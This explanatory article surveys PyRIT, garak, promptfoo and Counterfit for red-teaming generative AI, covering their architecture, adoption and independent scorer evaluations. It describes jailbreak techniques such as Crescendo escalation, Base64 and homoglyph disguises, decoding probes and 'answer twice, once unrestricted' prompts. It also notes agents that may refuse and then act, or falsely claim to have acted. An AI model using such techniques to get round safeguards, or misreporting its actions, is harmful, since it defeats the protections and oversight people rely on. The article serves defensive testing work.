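# PyRIT and other open-source AI red-teaming tools: design, adoption and criticism

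## How PyRIT works and how Counterfit, garak and promptfoo differ

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is an open-source toolkit from Microsoft for finding security and safety weaknesses in generative AI systems. It automates part of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. In a typical test, PyRIT sends many hostile messages to the target (the model or application under attack), stores the replies, and marks the ones that count as failures.

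Many of these messages are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Injection is most dangerous with agents, AI systems that use tools to do things like send email or run code, because a hidden instruction can make them take real actions.

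Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft's new red team combo AI agents*, and when the team turned to generative AI in 2022 it found manual testing slow. Microsoft gave three reasons in its launch announcement for PyRIT. The same input can produce different outputs, so a tester learns little from one failed attack. Testers must look for offensive or false content as well as security holes. The systems also vary, from stand-alone chat windows to assistants inside other software, and some accept sound and images. In the announcement's example, the team tested one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants by picking a category of harm, generating several thousand malicious prompts and having PyRIT evaluate the replies. Microsoft estimates that this took hours instead of weeks, but gives no breakdown of the saving.

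*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of the Microsoft team's work, points out that repeated attempts also let testers estimate how likely a given failure is. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. Microsoft has never presented automation as a substitute for human testers. According to the launch announcement, automation handles routine work and identifies areas that deserve a closer look, while testers still probe by hand for blind spots.

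Gary Lopez, who publishes as Gary D. Lopez Munoz, started PyRIT. The launch announcement credits him with creating it, names Richard Lundeen, Roman Lutz, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda and Amanda Minnich as the engineers, and thanks 27 other contributors. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, October 2024) describes the design. Lopez is the first of its twenty authors, all at Microsoft. The tool grew out of one-off scripts, and the team added features as it needed them for its own tests.

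### The six parts of PyRIT

Lopez Munoz and colleagues divide PyRIT into targets, datasets, converters, scorers, memory and orchestrators. Users can extend each part or write their own version.

PyRIT connects to the system under attack through a target component. The first release could reach models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Version 1.2.1 can also reach services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, among others, according to its download page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*. PyRIT can also operate a web page through an automated browser, so a team can test its finished application, including any filters and instructions around the model, as well as the model alone.

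Datasets hold what the tester wants to look for, either as fixed prompts or as templates with blanks to fill. PyRIT now separates the objective from the prompt. The objective might be to get an offensive joke out of the model, and the prompt might wrap that request in a sentimental story. This helps with scoring, because a scorer given only the story may miss the attacker's goal.

Converters rewrite a prompt before PyRIT sends it. They can translate it, encode it in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), or replace its letters with similar-looking characters. Testers use them because a model that refuses a plain request may not recognise the same request in disguise. Some converters apply a mechanical rule, and others use a language model. A tester can also convert part of a prompt, for example by translating only the first half.

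A scorer determines whether an attack worked. It may be a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts text into fixed categories) or a language model prompted with a question about the reply. Some scorers return true or false. Others return a number on a scale, and the tester sets the threshold above which an attack counts as a success.

Memory stores the prompts and replies so that testers can analyse a conversation later, share it with colleagues or resume an interrupted scan. Orchestrators ran the attack. They took material from a dataset, passed it through any converters, sent it to the target, passed the reply to a scorer and determined the next step. Version 0.10 reorganised this part of the code, and Microsoft now calls the components "attacks" in its *Releases*. Older tutorials still use the term "orchestrators".

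### One attack, turn by turn

The simplest attacks send one message and score one reply. A multi-turn attack runs over a whole conversation, usually with each message adapted to the last reply. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, part of PyRIT's documentation, covers several, of which the most basic has the plain name Red Teaming. The tester writes an objective in ordinary language and chooses a target, a scorer and an attacker model, which is a language model told to write the messages that go to the target. PyRIT then works through a loop:

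1. The attacker model writes a message aimed at the objective.
2. Converters, if the tester has chosen any, rewrite the message.
3. The target replies.
4. The scorer compares the reply with the objective.
5. If the scorer finds success, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker model writes a new message in light of the reply, and the loop repeats up to a turn limit, which Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack* sets at ten by default.

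A sample run in the documentation, from June 2026, shows the loop failing to get instructions for making a petrol bomb within a limit of two turns. The attacker model's first prompt was an indirect question about fiery drinks, and the target replied with a recipe for a spicy margarita. The second prompt requested the weapon outright, and the target declined. The scorer returned "false" with a short explanation, and PyRIT reported a failure after about 16 seconds. Microsoft chose the two-turn limit to keep the example quick, which left the attacker model only one chance to react to the target's replies.

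The example's code uses the model under attack to score its own replies. This avoids setting up another model, but a tester who copies the code unchanged will also be relying on the target to judge itself.

An ordinary commercial model may refuse to write attacks, so Microsoft advises using an attacker model without content moderation. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* mentions that Microsoft's own red team has uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4. Users elsewhere have to find and supply a suitable model themselves.

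More elaborate attacks generate the next message differently. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates. When the target refuses, PyRIT rolls back the attacker model's record of the conversation and tries another angle. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several lines of attack as branches and drops the weak ones. In the documentation's Crescendo example, the objective was to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. After two turns, the target had produced a long survey of old and new lockpicking methods, and the scorer gave it the maximum score of 1.0, with anything above 0.8 counting as success. A person reading the conversation might not agree that a survey meets that objective, but PyRIT reports success based on the score alone.

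### Three other designs

Counterfit came before PyRIT and, unlike it, was built for classical machine-learning models, which take an input and return a label or a number. Microsoft released it in May 2021, after 25 of 28 organisations said in a survey that they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. It is a command-line program that puts existing collections of attack algorithms, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, behind one set of commands. It includes practice targets that recognise handwritten digits, rate film reviews and flag credit-card fraud. In an evasion attack, Counterfit alters an input little by little until the model gets it wrong, so that a fraudulent payment, for instance, passes as a normal one. Other attacks try to copy the model.

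The red team started afresh when it moved on to generative AI. Microsoft explained in general terms in the PyRIT announcement that the underlying principles and the threat surface had changed. The two designs suggest that one practical difference was how to tell whether an attack had worked. A fraud model's mistake shows up as a wrong label, but a chatbot replies in open-ended text, which something has to read before anyone can call the attack a success. This is why PyRIT needs scorers, and attacker models that can hold a conversation.

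Counterfit now looks dormant. The last change to its code was in October 2023, according to a March 2025 check by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Microsoft had not marked it as retired by April 2026, when the project page still offered version 1.1.0.

Garak, which NVIDIA supports, is a scanner for language models. It tests them with probes, each a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, and its scorers are called detectors. The user chooses the probes and the model to test, and garak runs the probes and produces a report. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends it to developers who have just built a chatbot on an open model and want to check, using hardware they already own, whether anyone can jailbreak it.

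PyRIT contains an imitation of one garak probe. According to Microsoft's *Scenarios*, PyRIT encodes slurs or snippets of malicious web code in Base64, Morse code or another scheme, then prompts the target to decode them. The attack succeeds if the target repeats the decoded text. Judging the result takes little interpretation because the tester knows in advance which text to look for.

The prompts in garak's library are mostly fixed. In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Ian Webster counts 20 categories of them, drawn from published research and known exploits, with optional "buffs" that paraphrase, encode or translate a prompt. He also describes garak as centred on single replies, although it has experimental modules that search for new jailbreaks. Webster is the co-founder and chief executive of promptfoo, a competing tool, so he is not a neutral judge of garak's limits. He does not mention that a fixed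 library makes two models easier to compare, because both can be tested with the same prompts.

Promptfoo uses AI models to write attacks tailored to the application, based on its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and a description of its purpose. Webster's examples for a human resources chatbot include a request for colleagues' salaries and a message from someone posing as the chief executive. Promptfoo can also run as part of continuous integration, the automatic tests that software teams run on each code change. Webster reports that teams often run a small set of attacks on every proposed change and a full scan overnight.

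### Testing a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that can look up orders, and the shop wants to know whether a stranger could talk the chatbot into revealing a customer's details.

With PyRIT, the tester could begin from a scenario, a ready-made bundle of attacks, datasets and scoring. The leakage scenario offers twelve techniques, including role play, gradual escalation and requests hidden in images. The tester supplies a connection to the chatbot and the models that write and judge the attacks. By default the scenario draws at most four objectives from a general dataset about confidential information, so the tester would do better to add some that fit the shop, such as obtaining the delivery address for someone else's order. PyRIT tries the chosen techniques on each objective. Most scenarios also send the objective undisguised, which shows whether the techniques added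 anything. The scorer marks each conversation as a success or failure, and the tester gets the results together with the conversations.

Garak needs less input from the tester, but its results are less useful for this particular worry. The tester enters the chatbot's network address and selects probes, perhaps for prompt injection and training-data extraction. Garak then sends its stock prompts, uses detectors to mark the replies, and produces a report. The stock prompts don't mention the shop's orders or who may see them. A clean report would mean that the chatbot had resisted some well-known attacks, but it wouldn't show whether customers' addresses were safe.

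Promptfoo needs the connection and a description of the chatbot's job. A careful tester includes the rule that customers may see only their own orders. Promptfoo then uses the description to generate messages, such as one from a caller who claims to be collecting a parcel for a neighbour or one who pretends to work in the warehouse. It returns a pass or a fail, plus a report that ranks the problems by severity and groups them under published lists of AI risks such as the OWASP Top 10. Webster describes in some detail how promptfoo writes its attacks but does not explain how it classifies a reply as a leak.

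All three tools share a difficulty in this task, because a language model can generate a plausible but fake address, and no scorer can distinguish it from a real one by reading the reply alone. It is sensible to plant a fictitious customer in the shop's records before the test and search the replies for that customer's details.

### Promptfoo's comparison with PyRIT

In *Promptfoo vs PyRIT*, Webster describes promptfoo as a scanner that works almost immediately and PyRIT as a set of components for people who enjoy writing Python. He says promptfoo takes minutes to set up and PyRIT takes hours, but gives no timings to support either figure. He also says PyRIT needs manual configuration to generate attacks and test agents, and custom code to run in continuous integration.

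Much of this is out of date. Webster's sample code for PyRIT calls an orchestrator, the component that version 0.10 replaced. Since then Microsoft has made a command-line scanner the main way to run an assessment. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* shows a complete scan started with one command, and by June 2026 the tool came with ten scenarios. Microsoft's *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* describes a graphical interface, also started with one command, that lets the tester set up attacks, choose converters and read the results in a browser. PyRIT therefore no longer requires Python scripting for a standard scan.

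The rest of his argument still partly holds. Someone has to tell PyRIT where the target is and register the models and datasets that a scan needs, and Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* shows that a custom scenario requires writing a Python class. Microsoft says scenarios take "almost no effort" to run with default values, but that is as untested as Webster's claim about hours. Each vendor compares the tools differently, in a way that suits its own product. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which promotes a product from the security company Dreadnode, groups PyRIT and garak as tools that an operator must configure and run, and describes promptfoo as driven by configuration files, whereas Dreadnode's own agent accepts instructions in plain language.

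PyRIT has narrowed the gap with promptfoo on continuous integration but not quite closed it. Microsoft's *PyRIT Command-Line Frontends* recommends PyRIT's scanner for automated pipelines because it exits with a status code that other software can read, zero for success and anything else for an error. However, an error may only mean that the scan failed to run properly. A team that wants to block a release whenever its chatbot leaks an address needs to know whether the chatbot passed its tests, which promptfoo reports by default.

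Microsoft's answer is a separate tool, RAMPART, which uses PyRIT's attacks inside ordinary software tests. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes tests that pass or fail on each change and can run many times, with a rule such as requiring safe behaviour in at least 80 percent of runs. RAMPART supplies the attack strategies and evaluation methods, but the shop's engineers still write the tests from their own list of threats. Promptfoo would draft that list from a description of the chatbot, and this is the part of Webster's case that still holds despite PyRIT's newer interfaces.

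## Who uses PyRIT and how it has developed

Most public information about how PyRIT is used comes from the team that built it, Microsoft's red team. The team wrote the first scripts in 2022 and released the toolkit in February 2024. By October 2024, it had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, according to Lopez Munoz and colleagues. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* counts products instead of operations, and credits PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. One operation can cover several products, so the two totals may not cover the same work. Neither total shows how much of the work in a given operation was done with PyRIT and how much was done by hand.

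Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, and Roman Lutz, an engineer who builds its tools, discussed the work in a Talk Python podcast interview, *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. The team tests high-risk models, systems and features from across the company for problems ranging from ordinary security holes to AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons. Lutz's side of the team tries to remove the tedious parts of this testing.

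The Copilot exercise was tedious work of this kind, and Microsoft says PyRIT cut it from weeks to hours. Microsoft did not report how many failures the exercise found, or how often a person reading the same replies would have agreed with PyRIT's scorer.

### The Phi-3 operation

Lopez Munoz and colleagues give a much fuller account of one operation, which tested Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024. The red team spent six weeks preparing and covered 15 categories of harm. Its members played a low-skilled adversary, who asks for harmful material outright, and an intermediate one, who uses published tricks, such as encoding a request, to get round the model's safety training. They tested both single messages and whole conversations.

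The red team attacked the model, the developers retrained it to fix the weaknesses, and the red team attacked again. Harmful output fell over repeated rounds of this process.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that their percentages overstate how often the model misbehaves, because the team wrote its prompts to elicit harm. Ordinary users, who mostly ask for ordinary things, would see harmful replies far less often. The fall from round to round is easier to interpret than any single percentage, as long as the prompts stayed comparable, but it was mainly due to the retraining. PyRIT made it practical to send and score many prompts after each round, though the case includes no comparison with a cycle run without it.

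People also carried out the harder multi-turn attacks by hand, although PyRIT's attacker model is meant to adapt to a target's replies over a conversation. This makes the Phi-3 operation weaker evidence for PyRIT's more ambitious features, but it still supports the narrower claim that PyRIT is useful to an experienced team for bulk testing.

The six weeks of preparation also qualify the Copilot figure. PyRIT may well save weeks of sending prompts and reading replies, but someone still has to decide which harms to look for and what counts as a failure.

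### The Gandalf password game

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the automated conversation loop on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera. The player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and the defences get stronger with each level. In the paper, an attacker model plays the first four of ten levels. Microsoft had already included a Gandalf example in PyRIT's first public release.

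These are the easier levels, and a person wrote the attacker model's objective, which already suggested a tactic. The experiment shows that a model can follow up a suggested approach over several messages without further guidance, but not whether it would have thought of the approach by itself.

Each level has one correct password, but in the paper's transcripts the scorer accepts some answers that do not match it. These mismatches may be copying errors made while preparing the paper. If not, PyRIT recorded successes that the game would have rejected. Readers can spot the mismatches only because the correct password is known. A similar mistake would be much harder to notice in an operation like the one on Phi-3, where the scorer has to decide whether a reply is harmful.

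### Users outside the red team

PyRIT probably reaches more outside organisations through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing AI applications, than by any other route. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview of a service that builds PyRIT into the platform. Foundry already offered risk and safety evaluations, and the new service added simulated attacks. In November, Microsoft (2025) extended the service, still in preview, from models to agents. Customers get an attack success rate and can run the tests on Microsoft's servers, in regions that include France, Sweden and Switzerland.

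Customers of this service can use PyRIT's attacks without downloading PyRIT or visiting its project page, so public counts of the project's popularity will miss some of them. Microsoft has not said how many customers use the service. Its April announcement quotes a customer, the consultancy Accenture, but a testimonial chosen by the seller is weak evidence of how heavily anyone relies on the service.

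The security firm NCC Group has experimented with the open-source version of PyRIT. Its *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit* describes routing PyRIT's traffic through a proxy, a program that records each request on its way to a model, then running the basic Red Teaming attack and counting the connections. NCC Group used different models for the attacker and the target, and ran both through Ollama, software for running models on one's own hardware. The exercise was closer to studying PyRIT than to using it to test a client's product. Open code allows this kind of inspection, which lets a tester see exactly what PyRIT sends.

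Other developers have built on PyRIT. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a system in which language models carry out much of a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into software. The system's red-team component uses PyRIT and chooses among nine attack strategies. Databricks, a data and AI company, included PyRIT in BlackIce, a bundle of AI security tools that it publicised in January 2026. Bundling makes PyRIT easier to install, but people who download BlackIce may not use every tool in it.

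Microsoft's staff also teach newcomers to use PyRIT. Lutz gave an introductory session at the PyData conference in Seattle (2025) for teams that lack the tools or guidance to begin red teaming. When PyRIT launched in 2024, Microsoft offered a webinar with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance has since chosen PyRIT as the first tool in a series of evaluations. Its *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* cites "extensive use by Microsoft and other model developers" as one reason for the choice, but does not name the other developers there.

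Several outside organisations are publicly known to have tried PyRIT, packaged it or built on it, but much less is public about what they found. An outside account comparable to the Phi-3 one would have to describe a real product, the failures PyRIT found in it and what the developers changed as a result.

### From scripts to version 1.0

PyRIT stayed below version 1.0 for almost two and a half years. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code repository dates from December 2023 and the first release from 21 February 2024, the day before Microsoft announced it. Before version 1.0, the team changed the design repeatedly, which caused some difficulty for people who had written their own code around it.

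Lundeen (2024), one of the engineers, described part of the problem on the project's blog. By version 0.4, in August 2024, PyRIT had four multi-turn attacks with similar set-ups: the Red Teaming attack, Crescendo, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and PAIR, in which one model keeps refining a prompt against another. But the details varied. The Red Teaming attack, for instance, took an "attack strategy" where a user would expect to enter an objective. Such inconsistencies naturally result from adding each feature when an operation needs it, and they make the attacks harder to learn and compare.

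The scanner in version 0.7 was basic and could send only single messages. Version 0.8 extended it to most of the multi-turn attacks, but Microsoft warned that it was experimental and might change considerably. For version 0.10, the team rewrote large parts of the package, partly to give the scanner a better foundation. TrustThink's *PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI)* (2025) dates the trial version of this release to 4 September 2025. The rewrite replaced the database that PyRIT used for its memory and changed how users connect to models. It also added a way to evaluate the scorers, on which PyRIT's results depend. Microsoft promised to follow a deprecation strategy from then on, which normally means warning users before removing an old feature.

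*Agentic Security*, which describes a penetration-testing system, reports a different problem. For most of the project, PyRIT's requirements restricted part of the system to Python 3.12, until PyRIT version 0.14 loosened the restriction. The paper concludes that an early-stage tool can cause trouble through the software it depends on, as well as through changes to its own commands.

In spring 2026, Microsoft moved PyRIT from the GitHub account of Azure, its cloud business, to its main company account. The old repository's front page now directs visitors to the new address. Some indexes still list the old repository, so their contributor and activity figures can be out of date.

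Version 1.0 followed on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. Version 1.0 gave users a common registry of attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers, and added some techniques adapted from garak. It also renamed basic concepts, changed how PyRIT stores conversations and dropped support for code written for earlier versions. Teams have to migrate older scripts and saved results, and Microsoft supplies instructions.

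Rubinlake advises new users to start with version 1 and avoid that work. But it recommends only a trial for now, because the new interface is a few months old and people still need to review the scores. The trial would run PyRIT on one application and compare the findings with those of manual testing and garak. Success would mean reproducible findings that the manual testers had missed, a manageable number of false alarms and a known cost per run. Rubinlake sells help with implementing such tools, so it has an interest in readers adopting them. Its criteria are still sensible, and stricter than anything Microsoft has published about the Copilot exercise.

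PyRIT's current release on 4 December 2026 was version 1.2.1. On the download page, Microsoft now asks researchers to cite a newer paper, *PyRIT: Democratizing AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*, for the toolkit's design principles and the experience behind them.

### Stars, downloads and owners

The most commonly quoted figure for an open-source tool's popularity is its number of stars on GitHub, where most such projects keep their code. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives the following figures, collected on 9 November 2026.

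| Tool | Owner or main backer | GitHub stars | Latest release on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 4,777 | 1.1.0 (4 September) |
| garak | NVIDIA | 9,967 | 0.17.1 (16 October) |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | 26,998 | 0.125.1 (25 October) |

PyRIT had about 1,500 stars in July 2024 and has roughly tripled that total in a little over two years. It ranks fifth among the ten open-source tools in the index, behind the two in the table and tools from Tencent and Giskard.

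GitHub stars measure interest better than use. Anyone with an account can star a project without installing the software, and few people remove their stars from tools they have abandoned. A student who bookmarked the page also counts the same as a company that runs the tool every night. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of 28 projects, accordingly treats stars as a sign of social engagement and looks separately at project activity such as pull requests (proposed changes to the code). However, it also uses stars as evidence of adoption, inferring from them that people have continued to widely adopt CleverHans, an older library of attacks on machine-learning models.

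Promptfoo's lead is especially hard to interpret because developers also use the tool for evaluations, the routine tests of whether an application gives good answers. Many of its 26,998 stars may come from people who have never used it for red teaming. PyRIT is only for red teaming, which is a smaller field.

Downloads are a somewhat better measure of use. Rubinlake reports about 80,000 downloads of PyRIT from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, in the 30 days to 30 September 2026. That is far too many to come only from people trying the tool for the first time, but it is not a count of users, because an automated pipeline may download a fresh copy for every run and one busy team could account for thousands of downloads. A team that keeps its own copy of the code might not appear at all.

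Contribution records show some involvement beyond a small core. Ecosyste.ms lists 75 people who have changed PyRIT's code, four of them with academic email addresses. The release notes for version 0.9 list seven first-time contributors by GitHub username, but usernames often don't show whether someone works for Microsoft.

Promptfoo was an independent company when Webster and his colleagues built it, but Agent Security Index now lists it as part of OpenAI. The code remains open source, and the community edition is free up to a monthly limit. The security company CrowdStrike agreed on 3 November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, a rival whose paper *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* places PyRIT, garak and promptfoo among the most widely adopted tools. The sale had not closed when the index appeared on 9 November.

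A large AI company therefore backs each of the three leading tools in this comparison. Microsoft and OpenAI sell models and assistants that people test with PyRIT and promptfoo, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run such models. These companies give the tools money and staff, which Counterfit seems to have lost after 2023. But a customer who scans an OpenAI model with promptfoo is using the seller's own test. Open code offers some protection, because the customer can read and change the attacks and scoring rules.

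## Independent tests of PyRIT and its rivals

Few independent measurements of these tools exist. In an early one, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) at Fujitsu's research arm tested four open-source tools: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. Giskard comes from a company of the same name, and Meta built CyberSecEval mainly to find insecure or malicious code in a model's output.

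### The Fujitsu comparison

The researchers ran the four tools against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts in all. Each tool's own scorer counted the successes. The researchers then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to see how often the scorers were wrong. They used these labels to give each success rate a margin of error, which is meant to reflect the scorer's mistakes rather than the sample size.

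The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the four models for jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks.

| Tool and attack | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2 |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3 |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6 |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8 |
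| PyRIT, multi-turn attacks | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7 |

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak had the most effective attacks and PyRIT the most reliable scorers. Neither conclusion is secure.

Each tool sent different prompts and applied its own definition of success, so garak's higher rates may come from stronger attacks or from a scorer that counts more replies as successes. The weakest model also varied by tool and type of attack. Garak's jailbreaks succeeded most often against Command R, PyRIT's jailbreaks against Mistral Small, and PyRIT's multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o. The strongest model was more consistent. Llama 3 had the lowest rate in four of the table's five rows, though sometimes by a small margin. Someone choosing between models would learn more by running one tool on all of them than by comparing one tool's rate with another's.

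Two of the scoring mistakes that the study reproduces show how much definitions of success can differ. In one of garak's jailbreaks, the prompt tells the model to play an absurdly cautious character that won't even explain how to bake a cake. The model played the character and gave its name, but left out the colon that garak's detector required, so the detector recorded that the model had resisted. This was wrong by garak's own standard, because the prompt had changed the model's behaviour. But the reply was harmless, and many testers would not want to count it as a success.

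The other mistake came from a language model judging a multi-turn attack, a type that only PyRIT ran in this study. The attacker had told the target to answer each question twice, once normally and once without restrictions. The target refused in the first answer and gave advice on hiding one's tracks online in the second. The scorer identified the advice but misapplied its instructions, treating the whole reply as a failed attack because it contained a refusal.

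Garak's worst margin, 26.4 points, comes from a different group of tests, which exploit a model's biases about subjects such as ethnicity and religion. It applies to the result for Command R and is larger than the reported success rate of 23%. Brokman and colleagues say it corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

The evidence for PyRIT's scorers is weaker than the study's ranking suggests. The margins of error in the study average about 8 points for PyRIT, 9 for Giskard, 12 for garak and 16 for CyberSecEval. PyRIT's lead over Giskard is small, and half of PyRIT's figures come from multi-turn attacks with only 20 prompts. On Llama 3, those attacks had a success rate of 9% with a margin of error of 22.7 points, so the true rate could be more than three times as high.

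Some of PyRIT's margins also look too small. In a set of 20 conversations, one misjudged reply shifts the success rate by 5 points, yet two of the multi-turn margins are 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers presumably ran the prompts more than once, because 20 conversations scored once can't produce a rate of 31%. But the hand-labelled sample was too small for such precision. If the 1,000 labels were spread evenly over the study's 40 combinations of model and attack type, each combination would have about 25. A scorer that makes no mistakes on 25 replies could still have an error rate of about 10%.

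The study also used versions that are now old, PyRIT 0.2.2 and garak 0.9 from the second half of 2024, and did not test promptfoo. It excluded PyRIT's semi-automatic use, in which a person writes the first prompt and converters vary it, although this is closer to how Microsoft describes its own team's work.

### Changing only the scorer

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) is a later, more controlled experiment on scorers by the same Fujitsu group. They kept the target's replies fixed and changed only the scorer, so any difference in the success rate had to come from the scoring. They used garak 0.13.2 to run 25 categories of attack against three models, repeated each scan three times, and collected about 23,000 replies. Every reply was scored both by garak's default detectors, most of which match words or patterns, and by a language model, Grok-4.1, which used a general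 description of what counts as a successful attack.

The two scorers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. They were closest on garak's continuation tests, where they differed on 1.3% of replies. In the 2024 study, similar tests were in the group where garak had its worst margin of error. The contrast is a reason not to apply the 2024 error rates to newer versions of garak, although agreement between two scorers doesn't prove that either is right, and the models had changed too.

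To find out which scorer was more often right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 disputed categories. Its verdicts matched those of garak's detectors 72% of the time and those of Grok-4.1 89% of the time. The gap was widest where success was open to interpretation. On requests for malicious software, for example, garak's detectors matched GPT-5.2 on 21% of replies, against 95% for Grok-4.1. In the "Misleading" category, the detectors matched it on 2%. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the detectors and GPT-5.2 were probably applying opposite definitions of success.

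The default detectors did better in four categories. In one of them, which tests whether a model repeats text it saw in training, the detectors scored 88% against Grok-4.1's 79%. Simple matching suits that task because the expected text is known.

All these figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgement. In a check of 200 replies, it agreed with the paper's first author 93% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over replies that only GPT-5.2 counted as successes. Outside labellers would have provided a stronger check. The 72% figure also excludes the three categories where the scorers largely agreed, so garak's detectors may do somewhat better over a whole scan.

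Using a language model in place of only the few detectors where it helped most raised overall accuracy to about 82% and added $0.15 to a scan that cost about $14. Replacing all the detectors added $5.25. Accuracy peaked at just under 90% after 17 replacements, then slipped because the remaining detectors were already better than the language model.

Erez and colleagues didn't test PyRIT, so neither the 72% nor the 89% is a PyRIT figure. The 72% can't be applied to PyRIT because PyRIT relies much more on language models as scorers. One language model reached the 89% as a scorer, and two others reached 85% and 82% on the same replies. PyRIT's users choose the scoring model, and this evidence suggests that their choice could change the success rate they report by several points.

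### Three tools before one panel

The most useful later comparison of whole tools includes promptfoo but not PyRIT or garak. In *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, Bauke Brenninkmeijer compared promptfoo with DeepTeam and Evaluatorq. Brenninkmeijer works at orq.ai, which makes Evaluatorq. The tools attacked three models on their own, inside a poorly protected agent, and inside an agent whose system prompt contained explicit instructions on what to refuse.

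Each tool scored its own attacks. A panel of three language models then rescored all 5,624 attacks by majority vote, giving the tools a common standard that the 2024 Fujitsu comparison had lacked. The tools' own scorers counted between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel. DeepTeam ranked last under the panel's scoring but would have ranked first under its own.

| Tool | Success rate on the poorly protected agent | Success rate on the protected agent |
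|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

Better instructions in the system prompt made more difference than the choice of tool. In Brenninkmeijer's statistical model of the results, the type of target accounted for 39% of the variation explained by the four factors studied, and the tool for 17%. A low success rate may therefore be due more to the application's defences than to the scanner.

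Evaluatorq's first place deserves less weight because its maker designed the test. Brenninkmeijer acknowledges this possible bias, makes the data public and declines to name an overall winner. The panel made the scoring comparable, but the prompts still differed because each tool wrote its own attacks. A content filter also stopped the model writing DeepTeam's attacks, so many of them never reached the target. The agents had no working tools, so an attack on an agent's email access, for instance, could succeed only by making the agent write something that looked like a command to send an email.

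Multi-turn techniques succeeded about 28% of the time on average in these tests, while those that disguise the prompt, such as Base64 encoding, stayed below 13%. PyRIT offers both kinds, so a tester with a limited budget would do well to spend more of it on multi-turn attacks. The exact rates won't carry over to PyRIT, though. Against the protected agent, the Crescendo technique succeeded about 14 or 15% of the time in DeepTeam's version and 11% in promptfoo's, and PyRIT's version might do better or worse than either.

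### The Cloud Security Alliance evaluation

In another outside review in June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance worked with the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes guidance on AI security, to evaluate PyRIT's ability to test agents. They measured it against their earlier guide to red teaming agents and found it strong at sending prompts, running multi-turn conversations, scoring replies and keeping records. They also judged it easy to build into a software team's automated tests.

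The evaluators' main objection is that PyRIT evaluates only what an agent writes. It can prompt an agent to misuse its access to a payment system and score the answer, but it can't detect whether the agent made a payment or inspect the agent's internal state. It would therefore pass an agent that refuses a request and then carries it out, and flag one that falsely claims to have acted. The evaluators also found that PyRIT couldn't test several agents working together, didn't produce finished reports, and would be hard for beginners to use.

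They attach percentages to these judgements: more than 95% for core red teaming, 80% for testing an agent's responses, 40% for checking its actual behaviour, 90% for integration with automatic tests and 30% for reporting. The Cloud Security Alliance gives no formula for these figures, and they don't match a count of the entries in its table of capabilities. The 80%, for example, covers four kinds of test. The table marks three as fully supported and one as partly supported, which comes to 75% or 88%, depending on whether partial support counts as nothing or as half. The percentages seem to be the evaluators' overall impressions, so 80% shouldn't be read as a measured detection rate.

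An appendix contains what look like test results but are probably sample figures. They show the model refusing 18 of 20 prompts that tried to plant false memories, complying with one and giving one ambiguous reply. It refused 19 of 20 prompts that tried to make it misuse tools and gave an ambiguous reply to the other. The plan's scorer can answer only yes or no, so it couldn't have labelled a reply ambiguous, and the steps listed after the results begin with running the tests. Twenty prompts would also be too few for the plan's own standard, which is an attack success rate below 5% for a well-guarded model, because a single success in 20 is already 5%.

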